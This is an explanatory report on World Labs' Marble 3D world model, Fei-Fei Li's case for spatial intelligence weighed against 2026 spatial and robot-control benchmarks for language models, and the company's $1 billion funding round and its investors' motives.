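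To reduce blur, World Labs suggests that users supply more images, expand the weak region or switch to 1.1 Plus. It has less to offer when Marble departs from the input. At the launch, the company described worlds made from real photographs as "inspired by real-world spaces", which fairly describes what the tests found. That is good enough for a fantasy game, but an architect who wants to show a client their actual living room, or an engineer who needs a copy of a particular factory, has to check every wall.

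*From Prompts to Worlds* examined how people work with Marble. Participants created worlds online while thinking aloud, then filled in questionnaires. The researchers allowed only text prompts because they wanted to know how people express spatial ideas in words. A participant who disliked the position of a chair therefore had to rewrite the prompt and generate the whole world again. At 8 to 16 minutes per world, that allows roughly four to seven attempts an hour. Chisel and the panorama editor exist largely to avoid such full regeneration, so the result applies only to the simplest way of using Marble.

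### Everything in one piece

A user can't pull out a chair in the worked example's kitchen, because Marble's splats form one continuous scene and nothing in the file marks which splats belong to the chair and which to the floor. *WorldAct* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that such scenes also lack physical properties such as mass and friction, and therefore presents a system that takes a finished scene apart.

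Their software renders views of the scene and passes them to an AI model, which picks out objects that someone could plausibly move, such as jars and pillows. Another model outlines each object, and the software removes the splats that fall inside the outlines and fills in the hole in the background. The removed objects are usually incomplete because the original scene may show only one side of them, so another model generates a complete version of each object from its best view. The software then puts the new objects in the old positions, with meshes for collisions.

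Hu and colleagues tried this on six indoor scenes from Marble, including kitchens and storage rooms. People had marked the objects that should be movable, and the system extracted 78.8% of them. Without the AI model that searches for objects, it extracted only 23.8%. Processing a scene typically took about an hour on one consumer graphics card, compared with about five minutes to generate it.

This shows that developers can make Marble's scenes interactive with extra work, but about one object in five stayed attached to the room. The new objects also look complete but are not accurate copies, because a model generated their hidden sides. The method supplies the objects' shapes but not their weights, so someone still has to specify how heavy the jar is before a simulated robot can learn to lift it.

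World Labs has mostly responded with tools for developers. Users who want characters in a world have to add them in Spark or other software, according to World Labs' *FAQ*. Spark Physics, one of World Labs' *Interactive world examples*, puts moving objects and animated characters into a tavern made of splats. Players can throw objects, which bounce off the collider, but the developers had to add the moving objects, and the tavern's furniture stays fixed. Another example, Image Blaster, goes further by producing separate meshes for movable objects from a single image. World Labs never presented Marble as a finished simulator, and at the launch it named interactivity as a key opportunity for future models.

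The collider mesh is deliberately coarse. That is good enough for stopping a player at a wall, but a robot hand grasping a cup by its handle needs far more precision. The high-quality mesh looks better, but World Labs' *Mesh export* warns of holes, uneven surfaces and floating blobs, mostly around thin structures, glass, reflections, sky and areas that the input didn't show well.

The company attributes these faults to the conversion from splats. It advises users to compare the two high-quality meshes, which may have faults in different places, or to use splats instead. Splats work for anyone who only wants to look at the scene, but not for a developer whose simulator needs a surface. For colliders, World Labs also offers Collider Builder, a browser-based tool.

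### Film sets, games and buildings

Splats are a practical obstacle for game developers. Meta's researchers noted that the major game engines, Unreal and Unity, don't support them natively, and that well-optimised meshes run much faster on weak hardware. World Labs documents plugins for both engines. Its project collection, *Marble Labs*, includes Gaussian Mansion, a playable world whose makers combined Marble with other AI modelling tools and Unreal. Marble made the surroundings easier to produce, but the makers still needed a conventional engine to turn them into a game.

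Film-makers have fewer such problems, since a set only has to look right from where the camera stands. Preview, an early customer of the World API, is a workspace where directors turn an image into an environment, walk around in it to find an angle and take a 4K still. HTC's VIVE Mars has used Marble for virtual production, in which actors perform in front of computer-generated backgrounds. *Dream machine* (2026), an overview of AI in the creative industries, lists Sony Pictures as a user and gives a speed "40×" that of older virtual production, but doesn't explain what Sony timed. Building a background in five minutes instead of more than three hours would give that figure, but it wouldn't make the whole film forty times faster to produce.

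Architects have a similar use for quick backdrops. World Labs quotes SHoP Architects, which called adding a third dimension "in seconds" incredible and expected it to reduce misunderstandings with clients. Marble's drafts come closer to that speed than its full worlds do. A draft may be enough for an early conversation about light and atmosphere, but the later stages of design need exact dimensions, which Marble only estimates.

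*Re-thinking my Marble approach for background consistency*, an animator's post in an online forum, gives a less polished account of Marble than the enthusiastic customers the company chose to quote. The animator tried to film inside a bar, but small tables and stools stood in the middle of the area meant for the shot. From then on, the animator chose large, open spaces, kept the centre empty and added the props later. The images also needed cleaning up with another AI tool. The animator recommends treating a Marble world almost like the 360-degree background picture that animators wrap around a 3D scene.

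## Why Fei-Fei Li says AI needs physical context: her 2025 essay and the February 2026 Cisco talk

Li argues that AI built on language lacks physical context, meaning knowledge of where things are and what happens when they move. She made this case for World Labs in an essay on spatial intelligence published on 10 November 2025, two days before Marble opened to the public. She repeated its main points at the Cisco AI Summit on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the company announced the $1 billion round. The company's prospects depend partly on whether she is right, because customers will have less need for a separate kind of model if language models can pick up this knowledge themselves.

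### The November 2025 essay

Li's essay starts with evolution. Animals sensed and responded to light and touch long before any of them had language. According to Li, many scientists have conjectured that this loop of perception and action drove the evolution of intelligence. People still rely on it to catch a set of keys or to pour coffee without looking.

Li argues that abstract thinking also depends on spatial intelligence. One of her examples is the ancient Greek scholar Eratosthenes, who used shadows to measure the Earth. When the sun was directly overhead in Syene, it was seven degrees off vertical in Alexandria. That angle is about one fifty-first of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about 51 times the distance between the two cities. Li says text alone can't capture such achievements. The calculation can be written in one sentence, however, so her point applies better to how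 Eratosthenes came up with the idea than to the result.

Li describes language models as "wordsmiths in the dark". In November 2025, she wrote that even the best models that handled pictures as well as text rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. They also couldn't navigate mazes, recognise shortcuts or predict basic physics. She blamed this partly on the way models usually cut their input into one- or two-dimensional sequences of tokens, which in her view makes simple tasks, such as counting the chairs in a video, unnecessarily hard.

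Li's alternative is a world model that is generative (it produces consistent worlds), multimodal (it accepts many kinds of input) and interactive (it responds to actions). Its representation of the present must follow from what happened before. Given partial information, such as a depth map or a gesture, it should fill in as much of the world as possible. Li thinks a more advanced model might also predict what to do next when given a goal.

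Li called Marble only a first step towards this. A month later, the introduction to *What Comes After ChatGPT?*, an interview with Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025), identified physics as what current world models lacked.

Li also acknowledged in the essay that nobody had found a training task for world models as simple as the one for language models. A language model predicts the next token, and the developer's software compares the prediction with the real text. It is less clear whether a world model should predict pixels, shapes, forces or all of these. Li expected creative tools to come first, then robotics, and the largest scientific uses to take longest.

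### The Cisco talk

Li spoke at the summit with Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer. According to PYMNTS's *Fei-Fei Li Says AI Progress Now Depends on Physical Context*, she argued that as AI moves from analysis to action, its main weakness is its grasp of physical surroundings more than its reasoning in text. She called the ability to understand and navigate the physical world "the foundation".

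Marble was her main example. She said it kept scenes more consistent than video models do, but was still early and limited. She said game developers and virtual-production teams were using it to make environments, while architects were using spatial models to plan spaces and robotics groups were using them to test actions before trying them on a machine. Clinical researchers had also shown interest in generated environments for mental health research, in which a patient's surroundings matter but are hard to control.

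Li was cautious about the pace of progress. "Just because the North Star is clear doesn't mean the journey is short," she said. Text is plentiful and comes in a standard form, while physical data is scarce and varied. She compared the problem to self-driving cars, whose developers spent years collecting real and simulated driving data before they could offer even a limited service. Robots are harder because a car has to avoid touching objects, while a robot has to handle them without breaking them.

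She had sounded more optimistic a few weeks earlier. In TMTPost's *"I believe in humanity, not AI," Fei-Fei Li Tells NextFin Founder* (2025), she predicted explosive growth in spatial intelligence within one to two years. The two forecasts are compatible if the growth comes from design and entertainment, with general-purpose robots following later.

Cisco had advertised the session as being about trust, writing on its page *3D & AI* that trust would decide AI's next chapter and asking how to ensure that AI's values are human values. In its recap of the event, Cisco answered only in general terms, recommending a responsible approach with human agency at the centre. Li takes the same position in her essay. She wants AI to extend what people can do without replacing them, and she wants people to govern it.

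These principles concern who should be in charge, not how to give a model particular values. Physical context would help with one part of trust, because a robot that misjudges the distance to someone's hand is dangerous whatever its values are. But judging distances correctly wouldn't by itself stop a robot from doing something its owner doesn't want.

Cisco also had a financial interest in Li's success. Cisco (2025) announced on 20 November, less than three months before the talk, that its venture arm was investing in World Labs, and World Labs' *About Us* lists Cisco among its investors. So Cisco's invitation is weak evidence that the wider industry shared her view.

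### The argument as four premises

Li doesn't set out her argument formally, but the essay and the talk suggest these steps:

1. In evolution, perceiving and acting in space came before language.
2. Artificial intelligence needs the same foundation.
3. Models built on language lack it.
4. Providing it takes a new kind of model, which represents and generates 3D worlds.

If all four are true, world models are the next frontier of AI, as Li says.

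### Does AI have to follow evolution?

Li is right about the history, and she was still citing it in the autumn of 2026. In a podcast interview translated in 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she traced intelligence back to trilobites that sensed light in the sea 500 million years ago.

However, it doesn't follow that machines have to develop in the same order. Evolution could only build on animals that survived, so animals had to be able to find food before grammar could be useful to them. AI developers don't have this constraint, so they can train a model on text written by people who already had spatial intelligence, and connect cameras and motors later.

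Robotics researchers have already trained a model to act after it had learned from language and images. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google's SayCan system used a language model in 2022 to divide a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, while separate software moved the robot. A year later, Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, could directly output positions for a robot's gripper, although its largest version managed only one to three commands a second.

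Evolution does support the weaker claim that perception and movement may be harder to build than they seem to people, who use them without effort, because animals had hundreds of millions of years to refine them. That is a good reason to work on spatial intelligence, but it doesn't show which kind of model will achieve it first.

### Spatial tests of language models

The premise that language models lack spatial ability is the easiest to test, and the evidence has changed quickly since the essay. The research group Epoch AI tracks how often models can find the mistake in a piece of IKEA furniture from a photograph. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model found the mistake 28% of the time in November 2025, the month the essay came out. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about 80%.

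Some tests closely match Li's examples. In *SpaceAct* (2026), models solve 3D tasks, including mazes, by taking actions and observing the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 84.1%, compared with 6.8% for random valid moves. But seven of the ten leading models tested averaged only 25.6%. One maze, a four-by-four-by-four cube with opaque walls, was too hard for all nine models that completed their runs.

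Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests something closer to remembering a room. An AI agent gets about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and has to draw the floor plan. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human baseline, on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The score measures how the rooms connect, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the walls are the right length.

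*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on questions about pictures that test two-dimensional spatial reasoning, compared with 95.8 for people. The model scored 89.6 on those involving 3D or several views, a result the paper describes as approaching human performance. Boris Power, head of applied research at OpenAI, made the stronger claim that people's large lead over computers in spatial reasoning no longer existed, according to IT之家's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026).

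Power's claim is too strong, and Power works for the company that sells the model. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 95% of one set of left-or-right questions, but only 56.7% of questions about which way an object was facing. Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 72.2% on the questions about facing. Orientation was one of the three weaknesses Li named. The percentages are rough because some kinds of question in this test have ten or fewer examples.

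Models can also state a spatial fact and then fail to use it. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tests this with pairs of statements about a scene, one that the evidence supports and one that it contradicts. A model that accepts every statement judges half of them correctly but never gets both statements in a pair right. The best model overall, Qwen3.6-27B, judged 65% of the statements correctly but got both right in only 52% of the pairs. The test used older or smaller models than GPT-6 Astra, so its results are more useful for identifying the kind of mistake to look for than for estimating how often the newest models make it.

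Li's description was therefore reasonable for many models when she wrote it, but too pessimistic for the best ones a year later.

### A language model in a humanoid body

Answering questions about space is easier than acting in it. On 25 November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

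The firm set ten tasks modelled on household and light industrial work. A model had five practice episodes for each task, then kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each one afresh with a copy of those files, so it couldn't repeat a memorised sequence of movements.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model completed every navigation episode. On the other six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

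Li would expect most of the failures. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The models did best with rigid objects and exact goals, such as a piano key that stays in place and needs one press. Laundry is harder because a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

A few months earlier, language models had done much worse. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests in July. No model could make the same type of humanoid stand up from a collapsed position. With direct control of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks. The two studies used different tasks and controls, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress exactly.

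Tests on real robots support the same conclusion. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Speed and cost remain serious problems. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while language models could produce fewer than one. They paused the simulator while the model computed. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models ranked first and second in an index of robot-control systems, but the best one fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost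 about $115. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, projects that both figures could fall about tenfold within a year if recent progress continues.

### Does a model need explicit 3D?

Li is more flexible about how a model represents a world than World Labs' products might suggest. In the essay, she left open whether a model should use explicit geometry internally, asking only that it be able to output an explicit version for the many uses that need one. TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models* likewise reported that she defended explicit 3D as part of a hybrid approach. World Labs' RTFM stores a world as frames.

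There is a good reason to expect that a model can learn about space from ordinary video. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here Z is the distance to an object, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, B is how far the camera moved and d is how many pixels the object shifted. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the camera moves 10 centimetres, a cup that shifts by 100 pixels is one metre away, and a wall that shifts by 25 pixels is four metres away. A network that learns to predict the next frame accurately has to capture this relationship in some form, even if nobody gives it the formula.

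But video, like a single photograph, doesn't establish the scale of a scene, so a model has to learn it from something else, such as the usual size of a cup. Weight and friction are harder to see, but pictures have turned out to contain more information about them than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist said that robots from the company Physical Intelligence had learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter without force sensors. They learned from demonstrations in which people operated the robots remotely.

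Spatial relationships are harder to learn from text, since few people write down how far a cup moves across their field of view. But Li's objection that language is one-dimensional isn't decisive, because a 3D file is also stored as one long string of numbers, and a transformer can relate any part of its input to any other. Representing a room as a sequence may make learning less efficient without making it impossible.

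Some of the best results of 2026 came from models that kept an explicit record much simpler than a 3D scene. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles when it could carry notes forward. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an example of these notes, which listed the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms. Marcus, a longtime critic of purely learned systems, took this as support for models that write down the state of the world in symbols, but warned that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

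In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT Astra to a humanoid robot in a kitchen the system had never seen. They added a lasting spatial memory and ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. When a user asked for medicine that was out of view, the system used stored camera frames to find it. This supports Li's view that an agent needs to remember space, but the memory didn't require a model that generates 3D worlds.

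### Li's best reply

Li can fairly answer that the models that did so well in 2026 aren't the ones she criticised. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on AI agents that control robots, notes that people still call these systems language models although they now work with other kinds of data. Li anticipated this in the TMTPost interview, where she said that if people call every digital representation language, there is nothing left to argue about.

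Playground's data give Li's argument some support. Language models control robots by writing code, so models that code better should control robots better, and mostly they do. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted. On this index, a gap that size means about nine times the odds of beating a rival. Playground believes that AI companies are training their models specifically to use robots, although public results can't confirm it. If so, the companies improved their models by adding physical context, much as Li recommended.

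This reply preserves the claim that language alone isn't enough, but it weakens the case for a new kind of model. Li wrote in her essay that world models would need "entirely new approaches", but by late 2026 companies were making rapid progress by extending the models they already had. Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted it, because GPT-6 Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model whenever its connection failed.

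Li's case is stronger for customers who need a 3D environment rather than answers about one. An architect, for example, may want to walk a client through a planned building. Robot developers need environments where their robots can practise. Artificial Analysis tested its humanoid in simulated rooms that someone had to build, and a company training robots might want thousands of them. Marble can supply such rooms, although a robot that has to handle objects needs more than static scenes.

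General-purpose models may also compete for this work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it showed a house, a video-game world and a car transmission that the model had built in 3D. Williams expects roboticists to use it to generate new simulation environments. A developer could then use the same model to create the practice rooms and control the robot.

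## The $1 billion round of February 2026

At the start of 2026, World Labs had a product on sale and a valuation that press reports from 2024 had put at more than $1 billion. On 22 January, Bloomberg reported that the company was negotiating a new round. World Labs hoped to raise up to $500 million at a $5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the Bloomberg story, *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs reportedly raising funding at $5B valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources warned that the terms could still change.

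On 18 February, less than four weeks later, World Labs announced that it had raised $1 billion. Autodesk supplied $200 million of this, and the remaining $800 million was still $300 million more than the highest figure from January.

### What World Labs disclosed and what others reported

World Labs announced the round in a few sentences, giving the total and its aims and thanking AMD, Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity, Nvidia and Sea, "among others". The company didn't say who led the round, how much each investor paid or what valuation they had agreed on. Autodesk's contribution is public only because Autodesk announced it. World Labs didn't immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

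Andreessen Horowitz, one of the lead investors in 2024, isn't among the six, but a summary of the press coverage on the news aggregator Ground News names it as an investor in the February round. World Labs also lists the firm as a backer on its website, but that list combines all the rounds, so it doesn't show whether the firm invested again. The list also includes Samsung, Salesforce and three funds linked to the governments of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Some of these may be the unnamed "others" in the February round.

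The *World Labs Stock* page on Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the round as a Series C in three parts of $650 million, $300 million and $50 million. These add up to the full $1 billion, but the page's records aren't complete. Its entries for 2024 total $189 million, while World Labs announced $230 million that year. Only visitors who sign up can see the share prices.

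World Labs' job postings give a better idea of how it planned to use the money than the broad aims in its announcement. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026) reports openings for a specialist in 3D reconstruction and a research engineer to work on simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which lets a robot map an unfamiliar place while tracking its own position. Marble invents much of every scene, but a robot needs a map of its actual surroundings, so the company was evidently preparing to do more than improve Marble.

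### How much of the company $1 billion bought

The only valuation in the press is the $5 billion reported in January, and it is unclear from the reports whether this was pre-money or post-money. If World Labs was worth $5 billion before the investment, it was worth $6 billion afterwards and the investors received one sixth of it, but if $5 billion was the value afterwards, they received one fifth.

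A third possibility is that the $5 billion included the smaller sum of $500 million discussed in January. The company would then have been worth $4.5 billion without the new money. If it sold twice as many shares at the same price, its value after the round was $5.5 billion.

| Meaning of the $5 billion | Value before the round | Value after the round | All new investors | Autodesk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
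| Before any new money | $5 billion | $6 billion | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Including $500 million | $4.5 billion | $5.5 billion | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| Including $1 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion | 20% | 4% |

These percentages assume that everyone paid the same price per share, which is uncertain because the round had three parts. Companies sometimes raise money early through loans that turn into shares at a discount when the main round closes. For example, if World Labs was worth $5 billion before the round and the $300 million part came in at a 20% discount, that part bought as many shares as $375 million would have at full price. The new investors' stake would then be 17.7% instead of 16.7%. Cisco's investment of November 2025, which came between the two announced rounds, could have been an early loan of this kind, although nothing confirms it.

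Later reports don't settle whether the $5 billion valuation included the new money. In September, Deutscher (2026), in *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*, wrote that AMD had backed the round "at a $5 billion valuation", according to an extract on Toolradar. The sentence doesn't specify which valuation it means, and it may only repeat the January figure. The stock-data site TipRanks explicitly calls the $5 billion post-money, but its page is poor evidence because it dates the round to June 2026 and labels it Series B.

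The final price may also have been based on a figure other than $5 billion. Investors put in twice as much as World Labs had reportedly asked for, and a company with that much demand for its shares can often raise the price.

#### Fidelity's filings

Filings by Fidelity's funds could in principle be used to estimate World Labs' valuation, because American mutual funds have to publish their holdings, including shares in private companies. Fidelity (2026) lists the number and total value of the shares in each of its Growth Company K6 Fund's holdings. The fund held 12,400 shares in the robotics company Physical Intelligence, for example, and valued them at $3,366,476, or about $271 each. A similar entry for World Labs would give an estimate of its share price, which could be multiplied by its total number of shares, though that number would have to come from another document.

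The K6 fund's list of holdings for 28 February 2026 includes shares in another company that the fund bought on 18 February, the day of the announcement, but it doesn't include World Labs. Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2026) doesn't include World Labs in the July list for Contrafund, a much larger fund, either. Fidelity manages many other funds and accounts, so these two lists don't cast doubt on its investment, but they don't give a price for World Labs' shares.

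The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) confirmed that it had represented AMD in the round but did not give the size of AMD's investment. The new investors' combined stake is therefore still most likely between 16.7% and 20%, a range that depends on a valuation from unnamed sources.

### Other large rounds of 2026

Three weeks after World Labs' announcement, AMI Labs, a younger company that also works on world models, raised slightly more. Yann LeCun started AMI after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported on 10 March that AMI had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Sacra's *AMI Labs* puts the post-money valuation at about $4.5 billion, which agrees with Bloomberg's figures. AMI's new investors therefore received about 23% of the company.

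AMI was less than three months old. World Labs had existed for two years and was selling Marble, but its reported valuation before the round was only $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion higher than AMI's. This gap suggests that investors in both rounds were paying mostly for well-known founders and the prospects of the field, though the two companies differ in too many ways for it to measure what Marble was worth.

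The video-generation company Runway raised $315 million a few days before World Labs' announcement. Its newest model, GWM-1, lets robotics companies test their software in simulations, a use World Labs also intended for Marble. Together, the three companies raised more than $2.3 billion in about a month.

A billion dollars was a modest sum by the standards of AI in 2026. The law firm Cravath (2026) calculated that AI companies accounted for 86% of the value of American venture capital deals in the first half of the year. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion, and Project Prometheus, a company co-founded by Jeff Bezos to develop AI for engineering and manufacturing, raised $12 billion. With so much money available, World Labs' $1 billion round is weaker evidence about its technology than it would have been a few years earlier.

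### What the backers stood to gain

#### Nvidia

Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies use to train AI models. It had already backed World Labs through its venture arm in 2024, and it also invested in Runway and AMI, which take competing approaches to world models. Nvidia can profit whichever approach succeeds, because all three companies need large amounts of computing power.

Nvidia also makes Isaac Sim, a simulator for training and testing robots. If Marble makes it cheap to create good simulated rooms for robots to practice in, more robot developers may use simulation, which would help Nvidia sell chips. But Nvidia also partly competes with World Labs, because it develops its own world models, called Cosmos.

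#### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that makes money when the companies it backs are sold or go public, was involved with World Labs before the company existed. According to a profile of World Labs by the research firm Contrary, Li and Justin Johnson discussed their ideas with Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz at a dinner in early 2023.

An early investor has a particular reason to buy again, because new shares dilute its stake. Suppose a firm owns 10% of World Labs before the $1 billion round, and the company's pre-money valuation is $5 billion. If the firm buys nothing, its stake shrinks to 8.3%. To keep its 10%, it has to buy a tenth of the new shares, which costs $100 million. This makes sense if the firm expects the company's value to keep rising.

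A new round at a higher price also raises the paper value of the shares an early investor already holds. The same 10% stake would have been worth $100 million at a $1 billion valuation and $500 million at $5 billion. An early investor's willingness to pay the new price is therefore weaker evidence than a newcomer's that the price is right.

#### Fidelity

Fidelity Management & Research Company manages mutual funds and had no chips or design software to sell to World Labs, so its investment is better evidence than most that the shares looked attractive at that price.

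The K6 fund's investment in the chipmaker Cerebras shows what Fidelity can hope for from a private technology company. The fund paid $27.7 million for shares in September 2025 and valued them at $68 million by the end of February. By July, Cerebras shares had a stock-market ticker. Some of the fund's other holdings are almost worthless. At the end of February, it valued its 171,416 ordinary shares in the electric-bicycle company Rad Power Bikes at two dollars in total. A fund with hundreds of holdings can afford some failures if a few investments do as well as Cerebras.

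#### Emerson Collective and Sea

Laurene Powell Jobs founded Emerson Collective, which combines philanthropy with business investments. Its investment in World Labs could pay off financially, as Fidelity's could. It also fits Emerson's social aims, since Li presents World Labs' technology as a way to extend what people can do, with uses in education and science.

Sea is a Singapore company that owns the online marketplace Shopee and the games publisher Garena. Both could use cheap 3D scenes. For example, Garena could use them for game worlds and Shopee could use them to show furniture in a room. Games are the more obvious use, but Garena's best-known game, *Free Fire*, is popular on inexpensive phones, which struggle to draw millions of splats. Sacra also lists Sea among AMI's investors, so Sea was probably interested in world models generally as well as in Marble.

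### AMD's ties to World Labs

AMD's reasons are better documented than the other chipmaker's. AMD makes Instinct GPUs, data-centre chips that compete with Nvidia's. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, performs many calculations at once, which suits it to drawing pictures and running neural networks. AMD needs more than fast hardware to win customers from Nvidia, because developers have written and tuned much of the world's AI software for Nvidia's chips. A developer who switches may have to rewrite parts of a program and work out why other parts have become slow.

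The technical partnership that the two companies began in 2025 covered both training and inference, the computation that a finished model performs for each user. World Labs needs both because it has to train every new version of Marble and then use several minutes of processing for each world a customer orders. If Marble became popular, inference could eventually use more chips than training.

This work offered AMD a customer whose needs differ from a chatbot company's, because World Labs generates images and 3D scenes as well as processing text. Its engineers could find problems in AMD's software that language models wouldn't reveal, and AMD could then fix them for other customers too. World Labs gained a second supplier, which is useful when chips are scarce and gives a buyer some bargaining power over Nvidia.

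On 5 January 2026 Li joined AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, on stage during the company's keynote at CES, a large electronics trade show in Las Vegas. AMD could use Li's reputation to show that serious AI researchers were working with its chips, and World Labs reached a far larger audience than its own. Bloomberg reported the funding talks 17 days after the keynote.

On 19 March, a month after the round, AMD said it was "doubling down" on World Labs and expected the company to expand its computing for world models on Instinct GPUs. The two companies would continue to work on "workload optimization", or adapting software to make better use of a chip. AMD also promised to work with its cloud partners to help World Labs reach customers.

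The mention of cloud companies suggests that World Labs rents at least some of its AMD chips instead of buying them. AMD didn't publish the number of chips, their cost or the size of its investment. It also didn't say that World Labs would stop using Nvidia's chips. The statement shows that AMD expected its investment and its chip business to support each other, but not how much business it expected.

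### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics object that this can make demand look stronger than it is.

A chipmaker might invest $100 million in a startup, which then spends $80 million on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $40 million to make, the chipmaker would report $80 million in sales and a $40 million profit on them. It wouldn't have to subtract the $100 million, because the shares it received count as an asset. But its bank balance would fall by $60 million, since it would pay out $140 million and receive $80 million. Whether it really gained would depend on the value of the shares, which would depend on whether the startup could find customers of its own.

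If the startup fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Telecoms manufacturers such as Lucent lost both loans and future sales in the same way around 2000, when many of the customers who had borrowed from them to buy their equipment went bankrupt.

A supplier's investment can also raise the startup's valuation. Suppose the chipmaker expects the investment to bring it $30 million in extra profit from chip sales. It can then pay $100 million for shares worth $70 million and still break even. Someone who sees only the share price might conclude that the startup is worth about 43% more than it is.

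#### AMD's larger deals

AMD has made several much larger agreements that link shares to chip sales. It is to supply Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with GPUs that use up to two gigawatts of electricity. It has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, a maximum five times the size of the whole World Labs round. The deal resembles the textbook arrangement, although AMD says only that it will invest "in the future".

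In its deals with two other customers, AMD gives shares instead of receiving them. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares on fixed terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares in an agreement to deploy six gigawatts of GPUs. It gave Meta a similar warrant, which takes effect in stages as AMD ships the chips. The warrants work more like a discount paid in shares, because AMD gives these customers no cash to spend on GPUs. Existing AMD shareholders bear the cost, since each ends up owning a smaller part of the company.

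The discount can be very large. At the end of February, Fidelity's K6 fund valued its AMD shares at about $200 each. At that price, 160 million shares are worth about $32 billion, before subtracting what the customer pays for them.

#### How well the charge fits World Labs

World Labs took money from two chipmakers and needs a lot of chips, so it partly fits the pattern. The strongest evidence is that AMD announced its investment and the expansion on Instinct GPUs together in its March statement. The evidence for Nvidia is weaker. World Labs had demonstrated its frame-by-frame model on an Nvidia chip in October 2025, but that doesn't show that Nvidia's investment led to any purchases.

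There is no evidence that either chipmaker made its investment conditional on World Labs buying its chips. A company that trains large models has to spend heavily on computing whoever its investors are. The work with AMD also began before the February round, so the new investment can't have prompted it, although AMD had been a shareholder since 2024.

Because both AMD and Nvidia invested, it is less likely that the money formed a closed circle, with a chipmaker's investment returning to it as chip purchases. World Labs could have spent Nvidia's investment on AMD's chips, or the reverse. It also raised at least $200 million from Autodesk, along with money from Fidelity, Emerson Collective and Sea, so AMD and Nvidia together supplied less than $800 million, and possibly far less.

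Even if World Labs had spent all the money it received from AMD on Instinct GPUs, the purchases would have added little to AMD's reported sales compared with agreements measured in gigawatts. The concern about the valuation is harder to dismiss, because AMD, Nvidia and Autodesk all had business reasons to accept a high price. If Fidelity paid as much per share as they did, the price probably wasn't far above what a purely financial investor would accept. But the round was divided into three parts, so Fidelity may have received better terms.

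Many such arrangements could also fail together. The damage would spread furthest where companies had borrowed to buy their chips, because banks and other lenders would lose money if those companies couldn't repay.

World Labs raised the money by selling shares rather than borrowing, so it never has to repay it. If the company had failed, its investors would have lost up to $1 billion. Outsiders can't calculate how much of the chipmakers' money came back to them, because they would need to know how much each chipmaker invested and how much World Labs spent on its chips.

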